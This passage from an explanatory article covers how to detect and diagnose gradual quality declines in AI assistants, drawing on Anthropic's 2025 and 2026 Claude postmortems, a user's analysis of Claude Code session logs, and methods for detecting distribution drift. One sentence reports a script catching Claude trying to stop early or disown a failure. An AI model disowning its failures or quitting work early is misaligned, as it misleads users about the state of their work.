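| Ramp | A gradual rollout; slow change in what users ask; a bug that strikes more often as traffic grows |
| Spike and recovery | A news event; a server failure; a faulty release that engineers quickly reverse |
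| Sawtooth (slow rise, sudden drop, repeated) | A model that goes stale between scheduled updates; a memory fault that clears at each restart; a judge that drifts between recalibrations |
| Recurring cycle | Different use on weekdays and weekends; a nightly job that slows the servers; reviewers on different shifts |
| Accelerating rise | A feedback loop that amplifies itself; a new way of using the assistant that spreads from user to user |
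| Levelling off | A rollout that is nearly complete; a feedback loop that dies away; a new group of users that has stopped growing as a share of traffic |

When a pattern repeats, its timing is often the best clue. With a sawtooth, the company can check what happened at each drop. If the flagged rate falls after every server restart, a likely cause is something that accumulates between restarts.

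Temporary spikes are the main nuisance for automatic detection. Yoon and colleagues estimate that typical changepoint algorithms would have a false-positive rate of 99.7% at Meta, because server failures, maintenance and bursts of traffic often move a metric temporarily. FBDetect therefore checks whether the metric returns to its earlier level before reporting a problem.

An accelerating rise is hard to tell from a ramp while the total rise is small. If the company's rate had grown by the same percentage every week, it would have been 1.76% at the halfway point, compared with 1.81% for a straight line. That gap of 0.05 percentage points is less than half of one week's standard error, so we couldn't tell the two apart even with all 26 weeks of data.

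### How a step comes to look like a ramp

A sudden change can also look gradual because of how the company reports the metric or releases its software. Suppose one fault raises the flagged rate from 1.4% to 2.22% among the conversations it affects.

A moving average spreads the jump over the length of its window. If a dashboard shows a seven-day average and the fault affects everyone from Monday, Monday's average contains one bad day and six good ones, so it rises by 0.82/7 = 0.117 points. It rises by the same amount each day and reaches 2.22% on Sunday. A 28-day average would spread the same jump over four weeks.

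A staged rollout has a similar effect. If the company gives the faulty release to another 10% of users each day, the daily rate rises by 0.082 points a day for ten days. Taking a seven-day average of that rate extends the ramp to 16 days.

When users install an update themselves, the curve has a different shape. Suppose 15% of those who still have the old version update each week. After w weeks, the share with the fault is 1 − 0.85ʷ, and the overall rate is

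1.4 + 0.82 × (1 − 0.85ʷ).

This gives 1.79% after four weeks, 2.00% after eight and 2.21% after 26. Half of the rise comes in the first four or five weeks and the curve then levels off, so updates at this pace would not explain the company's steady climb.

Several small steps can also look like a ramp, much as separate faults in Anthropic's Claude came to look like one decline. Four faults about five weeks apart, each adding 0.205 percentage points, would take the rate from 1.4% to 2.22%. A four-step model would fit these data better than a line, but with weekly samples of 10,000 conversations it would lower the first term of the BIC by only about 5. It has nine parameters to the line's two, and the seven extra ones would add about 23 to the BIC, at log 26 each. The line would therefore have the lower, and so better, BIC even though the steps were real. With 100,000 conversations a week,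 the first term would fall by about 50 and the four-step model would have the lower BIC. So when a straight line has the lowest BIC, the company can rule out one large step affecting everyone at once, but not a series of small ones.

### Lining the series up by version, date and user age

The company can often recover a hidden step by changing the variable on the horizontal axis. To do this, it needs to record each conversation's date, the release version that handled it, and the date the user joined.

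Aligning by release version means grouping conversations by the version that produced them and counting time from each version's release. In the staged rollout above, the overall rate on day five is 1.81%, but throughout the rollout the rate is 1.4% on the old version and 2.22% on the new one. The ramp disappears when the data is split this way, because only the share of users on each version was changing. If the rate had risen on both versions together, the new release could not be the whole explanation. This comparison is most reliable when the company assigns versions at random, because users who choose to update early may also ask harder questions.

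Aligning metrics by calendar date reveals anything that affects everyone at once, such as a holiday, a news story or a new judge. A step on the same date in every version and user group suggests a shared cause but doesn't identify it.

Aligning by time since a user joined shows how people's use changes with experience. Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of conversations from people in their first month and 2.4% of those from longer-term users, perhaps because experienced users attempt harder tasks. If sign-ups slow down and new users' share of conversations falls from 83% to 15%, the overall rate rises from 1.4% to 2.22%. Neither group's rate has changed, so a chart of the rate by time since joining would show the same curve at the start and end of the half-year.

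The effects of calendar date and user age (the time since a user joined) can't always be separated, because joining date plus age gives the calendar date. If a rate rises by 0.03 points a week for everyone, the same data can be described as a rise of 0.03 points per week of age, with a starting rate that is 0.03 points higher for each later week of joining. A step is less ambiguous, because a jump on one date reaches different users at different ages.

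### Comparing metrics before and after a release

Engineering teams usually compare a metric just before and just after a release instead of waiting half a year for a trend. This comparison produces many false alarms.

*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, checks its code for slowdowns. The system compares 12 to 24 speed measurements from before a code revision with 12 from that revision onwards. It raises an alert if the averages differ by more than seven standard errors and by more than 2%. If several revisions lie between two tests, it tests each of them to find the one responsible. In a year of data, engineers judged 12.5% of 3,912 groups of alerts to be false and had reached no verdict on another 31.2%, so 18% of the groups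 with a verdict were false. In 6.8% of the groups, engineers had added at least one alert by hand because the system had missed the problem.

Using a longer history can help. Daly, Brown and Ingo (2020), in *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions*, report that the database company MongoDB replaced fixed thresholds with a changepoint search over its past test results. Engineers then got far fewer false positives and caught smaller slowdowns. A person still reviews each changepoint.

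A before-and-after comparison is especially misleading during a slow climb. Suppose the company's rate is rising by 0.033 points a week for some other reason, and a harmless release goes out in the middle of the climb. The average for the eight weeks after the release will be 0.26 points higher than for the eight weeks before. The standard error of this difference is only 0.067, so the release appears to have caused a change of nearly four standard errors. Any other release near the middle of the climb would appear to have caused a similar change.

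Asker and Levy's *Detecting faulty deployments* explains how the monitoring company Datadog tries to avoid such errors. Its detector flags a release as faulty only if errors increase substantially, the increase coincides with the release, and it lasts. Checking whether it lasts takes time. Of the faulty releases that Datadog eventually identified, its models caught 25% after 10 minutes, 37% after 20 minutes and 63% after an hour. When a team releases every couple of hours, the increase may also coincide with more than one release.

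A better solution is to compare users or servers on the new version with others still on the old one at the same time. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes checks of this kind during staged rollouts. Daily and weekly cycles affect both groups, so they largely cancel out, as would the company's slow climb. False alarms still occurred when engineers set limits too tightly, compared groups that were too small, or monitored metrics that depended on unreliable outside services. Better default checks and tools that replay a proposed check on past data helped Meta reduce the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% over a year.

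Simultaneous comparison also has limits. If a new judge scores both groups more harshly, the difference between them may stay the same while the overall rate rises. A fault that takes weeks to build up won't show in an hour-long check. And when a company retrains a model in response to drift, the inputs may keep changing during the comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that the same drift can corrupt the retrained model, so it may win the comparison on its first day but lose a few weeks later.

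## How separate faults in Claude looked like one decline, 2025 and 2026

Comparing a metric before and after one release works best when only one thing has gone wrong. Twice in nine months, several faults overlapped in Anthropic's Claude, and each group of faults looked like a single decline to users. Both times, Anthropic published a postmortem that explained what failed and why, with enough dates to retrace the diagnosis.

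### August and September 2025

In summer 2025 Anthropic offered several Claude models, including Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Customers could use them through Anthropic's own products and its interface for developers (the API), or through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Early in August some users complained that the answers had got worse. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, Anthropic's account of 17 September, attributes the decline to three faults:

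| Fault | Dates | Traffic it touched | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Worse answers, with no distinctive sign |
| Corrupted output | From 25 August; to 28 August on Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, to 2 September on Sonnet 4 | Some requests on Anthropic's own servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
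| Compiler fault | From 25 or 26 August; to 4 September on Haiku 3.5, to 12 September on Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Poor word choices that came and went |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and many more requests were misrouted. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to such a routine change. Even a perfect changepoint method would have dated the jump to 29 August, although the routing error had begun 24 days earlier.

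The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests would probably go there too. This changes how the failures are spread. If each conversation has 50 requests, 0.8% of all requests are misrouted, and the system chooses a server afresh each time, a third of conversations will contain at least one misrouted request, but only 6% will contain two or more. If the system instead keeps each conversation on its first server, 0.8% of conversations will be misrouted from start to finish and the rest will be unaffected. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing a few users have a terrible experience while the others see no problem.

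Stickiness also makes sampling less reliable. In the fully sticky case, 10,000 requests from 200 conversations carry only as much information about the routing error as 200 independent requests. The standard error of the misrouted share rises from 0.09 to 0.63 percentage points, and the sample has a 20% chance of containing no misrouted requests.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This is higher than the 16% peak, which is the share of requests affected in a single hour, because someone who sends hundreds of requests over several weeks has many chances to hit the fault.

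The compiler fault was the hardest to reproduce. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then chooses at random among the likeliest ones. In December 2024, engineers found that on TPUs, Google's AI chips, the system occasionally dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it.

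But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Failures also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

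Anthropic found the faults in stages. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a late-August notice that an update to the software that runs the models had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 28 August. The dates match those of the corrupted output, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. On 9 September the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two more bugs as resolved, and three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3. Engineers who find a fault on one model have good reason to check every other model that runs on the same servers.

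Anthropic's checks, including benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Sampling error also made the decline hard to detect. Suppose Claude normally passes 70% of a benchmark's tasks, but only 20% on a wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the pass rate falls by 0.4 percentage points, and each of two runs would need about 105,000 tasks for that drop to equal two standard errors. At the 16% peak, the pass rate falls by 8 points, and about 260 tasks per run are enough. The benchmark can detect either drop only if its requests go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

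Users noticed the decline, but their complaints were a poor guide to its causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged that the service had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the failures directly.

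### March and April 2026

The second group of faults lay in the software around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three changes, which affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork:

| Change | Dates | Traffic it touched | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
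| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code; a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium deliberately, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter for most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. It told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on medium.

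The deletion bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation history so that it can later see why it made a particular edit. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it kept clearing reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had done things. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored text that would have made each request cheaper, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

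Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use all missed this bug. It appeared only in stale sessions, which a benchmark that runs each task without a break would never create. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

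The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The postmortem doesn't give the sampling error, the number of evaluations, or whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. With many evaluations, one score may drop by chance, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely.

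An outside benchmark could not easily have detected a change of this size. MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must be about 13.8 percentage points to reach significance with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. Collecting 1,400 tasks takes four weeks, but the brevity instruction was live for only four days. In early April, a commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that the tracker showed no problem, but this was weak evidence against a small decline.

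None of the three changes was active from 11 to 15 April, so a good daily metric should have recovered then, except among users who had not yet installed the fix. Anthropic published no daily metric to check this against. It also did not say how many users or sessions each change affected, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each contributed.

### The analysis of 6,852 session files

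In early April, before Anthropic had explained the decline, a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page drew wide attention. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified its author as Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD. The complaint contained an analysis of 6,852 session files, the logs that Claude Code stores on a user's computer. The logs belonged to engineer Ben Vanik, who published the analysis, with text written by Claude, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

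One of the main measures is how many files Claude read for each file it edited, because an agent that edits without reading first is more likely to break something. Here is the weekly ratio beside the changes that Anthropic has dated:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Change in that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Claude starts deciding for itself how long to reason (9 February) |
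| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default (4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Deletion bug begins (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The ratio fell most before any of these changes, although the first figure covers only three days. It fell again after 9 February. It shows no clear step on 4 March or 26 March, and the logs end on 1 April, before the brevity instruction existed. The decline in these logs is therefore a poor match for the faults in the postmortem.

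Vanik's report attributes the decline in quality to a loss of reasoning. From 5 to 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped showing Claude's reasoning in the logs, and the report says the decline "correlates precisely" with this change. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on 6 April, in the Hacker News thread on Laurenzo's issue, that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. He suggested that the missing text in the stored logs had misled the analysis.

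The report's own figures support Cherny on the display change, because they show that hiding the reasoning did not shorten it. Each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length correlates with the length of the reasoning (0.97 where both are visible), so Vanik could estimate the length even when the text was missing. The estimated median was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 after the text had disappeared.

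But the display change can't explain the earlier fall, because the estimate had already dropped from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, while all the reasoning was still visible. Cherny named two changes that could have contributed: adaptive thinking, which let the model decide how long to reason from 9 February, and the lower default effort in March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough, but Vanik wrote in the same thread that the problem persisted with it disabled and effort at its maximum. If those settings were in place throughout, neither change explains the logs.

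Vanik also began running more sessions at once. One to three ran at a time in February, and five to ten or more from early March, across ten projects. Monthly requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. According to the report, part of that increase came from Claude's wasted effort and part was deliberate. The report's healthy baseline, 30 January to 12 February, is also small. The 72 edits made without a prior read were 6.2% of that period's total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with some 14,900 for 8 to 23 March. A Hacker News commenter suggested that the code might have become harder to maintain because the agents had been adding to it so quickly.

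Two other findings in the report are weaker than they look. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or disown a failure fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. Vanik added the phrases it looks for in response to particular incidents, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. The other finding is that Claude reasoned less when servers were busy. The evidence is that the ratio between the hours with the longest and shortest reasoning rose from 2.6 to 8.8, but the 8.8 depends on an hour with 13 samples. Without that hour and another with 50 samples, the ratio is 2.6 again.

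The April postmortem confirmed that users had noticed a real decline, and the first two changes it described fit the complaints about shallow work and forgetfulness. It did not mention a decline in February or confirm that Anthropic had rationed reasoning by server load, and it said the company never intentionally degrades its models.

It also left out a possible cause that Cherny raised in April. After reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny found that every request used high effort, but Claude had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user then reported a huge improvement, while the user who supplied the transcripts still got poor results. Without a controlled comparison, we can't tell from these reports whether adaptive thinking was a fourth fault.

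### Breakdowns that separate the faults

With the right categories, a company could have told most of these faults apart:

| Breakdown | August to September 2025 | March to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product or direct API | Faults in both | Faults only in Claude Code and related products |
| Cloud platform | Only the routing error reached Bedrock and Vertex AI | No difference expected |
| Model | Opus 4.1 had only corrupted output; Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler fault | Opus 4.7 had only the brevity instruction |
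| Server | The routing error followed the long-input servers; the other two faults occurred on TPUs | No difference expected |
| Effort setting | No difference expected | Users who had chosen high effort themselves avoided the lower default |
| Idle time | No difference expected | Only sessions idle for over an hour lost their reasoning |

Comparing the products with the direct API is the most useful first step, because it shows which half of the system to search. In 2025 the API had the same problems as the products, which pointed to the servers and the software running on them. In 2026 Anthropic quickly established that the API was unaffected, which pointed to Claude Code. The comparison is imperfect because developers who use the API write their own instructions and choose their own effort settings. One Hacker News commenter also reported similar failures from Opus 4.6 in Copilot, another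 company's coding assistant. That doesn't fit a fault confined to Anthropic's products, but it is one person's impression.

At its worst in 2025, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI, compared with the overall peak of 16%. A customer who used Claude Code through Vertex AI wrote on Hacker News that they had never noticed a decline.

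Splitting by model works well for Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, but it would not have been enough for Sonnet 4, which had two and possibly three faults at once from late August. Engineers need a record of which server handled each request to separate those faults. They can also count each symptom separately. Stray Thai characters are easy for a program to find, and a daily count of them would have risen on 25 August regardless of the routing error. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process after the incident.

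Few companies would think to record idle time as a category. Suppose 5% of an assistant's sessions resume after a long break, and a bug raises the flagged rate in those sessions from 1.4% to 11.4%. The overall rate then rises by 0.5 percentage points, to 1.9%. If long breaks are equally common in every topic and language, and the bug does equal harm in each, the rate for each topic and language will also rise by 0.5 points. Seeing this uniform rise, the company might look for a cause that affects all sessions, even though 95% of them had not changed.

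## Testing whether the outside world has changed

Both declines in Claude came from Anthropic's own changes. The climb from 1.4% to 2.22% in the invented assistant could instead come from external drift, such as users asking harder questions. To check, the company can compare conversations from the first few weeks with those from the last few.

### Comparing old and new data

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical variable, such as the length of a user's message, in two samples. Let F_old(x) and F_new(x) be the shares of old and new messages with at most x words. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

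D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

If two samples of n messages come from the same distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) only about 5% of the time. For n = 10,000, this limit is 0.019. If 40% of the old messages and 43% of the new ones have at most 50 words, D is at least 0.03, so the test detects a change.

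The population stability index (PSI), a common tool for monitoring credit scores, compares the shares of categories, or of bins into which the analyst has divided a numerical variable. Its formula is

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose the assistant's topics shift like this:

| Topic | Old share | New share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 34% | −0.06 × ln 0.85 = 0.010 |
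| Writing | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Coursework | 20% | 16% | −0.04 × ln 0.80 = 0.009 |
| Medicine | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln 2 = 0.069 |

The PSI is 0.088. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a large change, so this shift would count as stable even though medical questions have doubled. The rule also doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and no real change, the PSI between two samples of size n averages about 9 × 2/n. That is 0.0018 for samples of 10,000 but 0.18 for samples of 100, so the PSI for a rare language could exceed 0.1 by chance most of the time.

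The company can apply both measures to outputs too, such as the length of the assistant's answers. A change there means the assistant is behaving differently, perhaps because of new questions or a new release.

Testing one variable at a time can miss a change in the correlation between variables. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) drew 50,000 examples each from an old and a new distribution that differed only in the correlation between two inputs, which was 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new. The correlation mattered because the model had to predict the product of these inputs, but KS tests on each input separately detected no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60).

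A classifier can compare all the variables at once. The company labels old conversations 0 and new ones 1, trains a classifier on part of the data to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. If the two periods are alike, about half of its guesses will be right. With 1,000 test conversations, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is strong evidence of a difference. The variables the classifier relies on most are a good place to start looking for what changed. But the difference may be trivial. If every conversation begins with the date, the classifier can reach 100% even if nothing of interest has changed.

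### Why large samples flag harmless shifts

No two months of traffic are alike, and a large enough sample makes any difference statistically significant. Suppose the share of messages with at most 50 words rises from 40% to 40.3%. With 10,000 messages from each period, the difference is 0.4 standard errors. With a million from each, it is 4.3 standard errors, even though such a small change would hardly affect the assistant. Testing many variables or testing every week adds more false alarms.

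A significant shift may also be in a variable that the model doesn't use. In another of Mougan Navarro's simulations, the average of an input that had no bearing on the right answer rose by one standard deviation. The KS test flagged the change, but the model's predictions and performance stayed the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers use drift as a stand-in for lost performance, although the two correlate only weakly. The company should at least decide beforehand how large a shift would matter, and report the size of each shift along with its p-value.

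### Detecting failure without labels

It would be more useful to know whether the new inputs make the model worse. Without labels we can't count its errors, but we can check whether other models that fit the old data equally well still agree with it. If the models agree on old inputs but disagree on new ones, the training data didn't determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the model may be getting them wrong.

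Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor on this idea called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It works on classifiers and has three stages:

1. **Train.** The last layer of a classifier normally gives each class a single score. D3M trains this layer to give a probability distribution over scores instead. Random draws from the distribution act as alternative versions of the model, while the average prediction remains the model's official answer.
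2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a batch of held-out inputs of the same kind as the training data. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, measures how often each disagrees with the official answers, and records the highest rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for a batch of new, unlabeled inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is above, say, 90% of the calibration values, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 10%.

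For example, if the maximum number of disagreements was 14 or fewer out of 100 in 90% of the calibration batches, a new batch with a maximum of 21 would set off the alarm. The last two stages need no labels. The deployed monitor doesn't need the training data either, which matters to hospitals that may not keep patients' records on every device.

The theory behind D3M covers an idealised version with two classes and assumes that the right answer to each input stays the same. Under that assumption, if the model's error rate rises and the family of models includes the true rule, the true rule is an alternative that fits the old data and disagrees with the model more on the new inputs than on the old ones.

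The reverse doesn't follow, because alternatives can also disagree with a model that is right. Nguyen and colleagues propose a condition under which it would follow. Let κ be an upper limit on the distance between the old and new input distributions, and ε the error that the models may make on old data. If disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), they argue, the model must have got worse. But they measure distance by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and no shift can meet the condition. The evidence that disagreement is a sign of failure therefore has to come from the experiments.

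Three of the experiments used shifts that are known to harm accuracy. One model predicted heart disease, with training data from Cleveland and Hungary and new patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Another classified small photographs (CIFAR-10) and then met a newer collection of similar ones (CIFAR-10.1). The last looked for cancer in tissue images from hospitals it had not seen in training (Camelyon17). These are the shares of harmful shifts that each method detected:

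| Method and batch size | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 inputs | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M, 50 inputs | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M, 200 inputs | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Detectron, 50 inputs | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier telling old from new, 50 inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |

Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training after deployment. It did better than D3M on two of the three datasets at this batch size. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at 50 inputs. D3M's figures are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well it detected the shift being tested, which an operator can't do before the shift has happened.

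Records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals provide better evidence that D3M ignores harmless drift. A model used them to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. When the researchers trained it on older records and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021, its performance barely fell and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed patients over 85 into the test data, performance fell sharply, and D3M and the rival methods all detected it. The company's assistant gives open-ended answers that don't fall into fixed classes, so D3M couldn't monitor it directly. D3M could instead monitor a judge that sorts conversations into flagged and unflagged, if the company trains that judge itself.

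Another approach monitors feature attributions, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered a prediction relative to the average prediction. In a linear model with independent inputs, the attribution of input i is aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where aᵢ is the input's coefficient and μᵢ is its average. An input that the model ignores has a coefficient of zero, so a shift in that input leaves the attributions unchanged.

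*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a detector. It computes the attributions for old and new data, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the inputs are affecting the model as they did before. Otherwise, the classifier's coefficients indicate which inputs' influence changed. In the simulation with the changed correlation, the attributions differed significantly (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰), although the KS tests on the inputs had found no significant difference.

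Mougan Navarro's thesis compared this detector with seven others, and its advantage depended on the kind of shift. As the researcher raised the correlation between two inputs, the detector's reading tracked it with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a simple measure of change in the predictions and 0.01 for KS tests on the inputs. On US income data with a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from the training data, KS tests on the inputs did as well as the detector.

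Attributions can also change when performance doesn't. In one simulation, two inputs swapped ranges, which changed the attributions but not the distribution of the model's predictions. And if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, an unchanged model will produce the same predictions and attributions. Mougan Navarro concludes that there is no general way to detect this kind of change, called concept shift, without new labels.

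### Dividing a fall in performance between causes

With some labels for the new data, the company can also estimate how much of a fall in performance comes from different inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and right answers. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method called DISDE for this. An analyst can compare the old and new relations only on inputs that occur in both datasets, so DISDE constructs a shared distribution S that gives most weight to those inputs. Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the model's average error on input x in the old and new data. The total rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

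- **Harder familiar inputs:** the average of R_old over S, minus its average over the old inputs.
- **Changed relation:** the average of R_new − R_old over S.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the average of R_new over the new inputs, minus its average over S.

To approximate S, DISDE trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Suppose the two datasets are the same size and the classifier gives an example an 80% chance of being new. The example gets a weight of 0.8 if it is actually old and 0.2 if it is new. Examples that the classifier confidently places in the correct dataset therefore get little weight.

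Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a model that used census data to predict whether people had jobs. The model was right about 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to a changed relation between the census data and employment, 1.4 to unfamiliar inputs, and 0.8 to familiar inputs that were harder to predict. The standard errors were 0.7 to 1.0 points, so only the effect of the changed relation is clearly distinguishable from zero.

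The researchers had created that result themselves by withholding people's education from the model. Marylanders have more education on average, and education affects employment, so similar people seemed to have different chances of a job in the two states. A change in a missing input had looked like a change in the relation between the measured inputs and employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

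In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. DISDE correctly attributed 17.2 points of the fall in performance to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to the other terms. The method works only if the two datasets overlap and the error measure is an average over examples. If the company used its judge's labels in place of the truth, DISDE would also treat a stricter judge as a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

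*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for dividing a change in performance among more than two causes. It uses Shapley values, which split a total fairly among contributors whose effects depend on each other. Suppose a model's error rises by 3 points if only the inputs change, by 2 if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and by 7 if both change. The inputs add 3 points if they change first and 7 − 2 = 5 if they change second, so their share is the average, 4. The relation adds 2 points if it changes first and 7 − 3 = 4 if it changes second, so its share is 3. With more causes, the method averages over every possible order. It estimates the error for each combination of changes by reweighting the old data.

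Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from US Midwest hospitals that included few older patients, and tested it in the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data narrowed the performance gap between the regions by 36.6%.

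To use this method, the analyst must know which variables cause which and must have measured all of them. Zhang and colleagues show why the causal direction matters with a model that predicts Y from X. A change in the average of X can raise the model's error if X causes Y, and a change in the average of Y can raise it by exactly the same amount if Y causes X. The correct attribution depends on the causal direction, which the analyst generally can't tell from the data alone.

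### Whether the users changed or the records did

All these methods assume that the recorded inputs are correct. Leest and colleagues distinguish an input's true value from the value the data pipeline records. In their example, a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the pipeline may have failed to match some users with their listening history and filled in zeros, in which case those users are as likely to stay as before. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but the service may need to retrain the model in the first case and should repair the pipeline in the second.

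A pipeline fault can look like a concept shift. Before the failure, users with zero recorded listening were mostly inactive and likely to leave. Afterwards, many of them were active listeners, so the relation between recorded listening and leaving changed, even though people's actual listening was still related to leaving in the same way.

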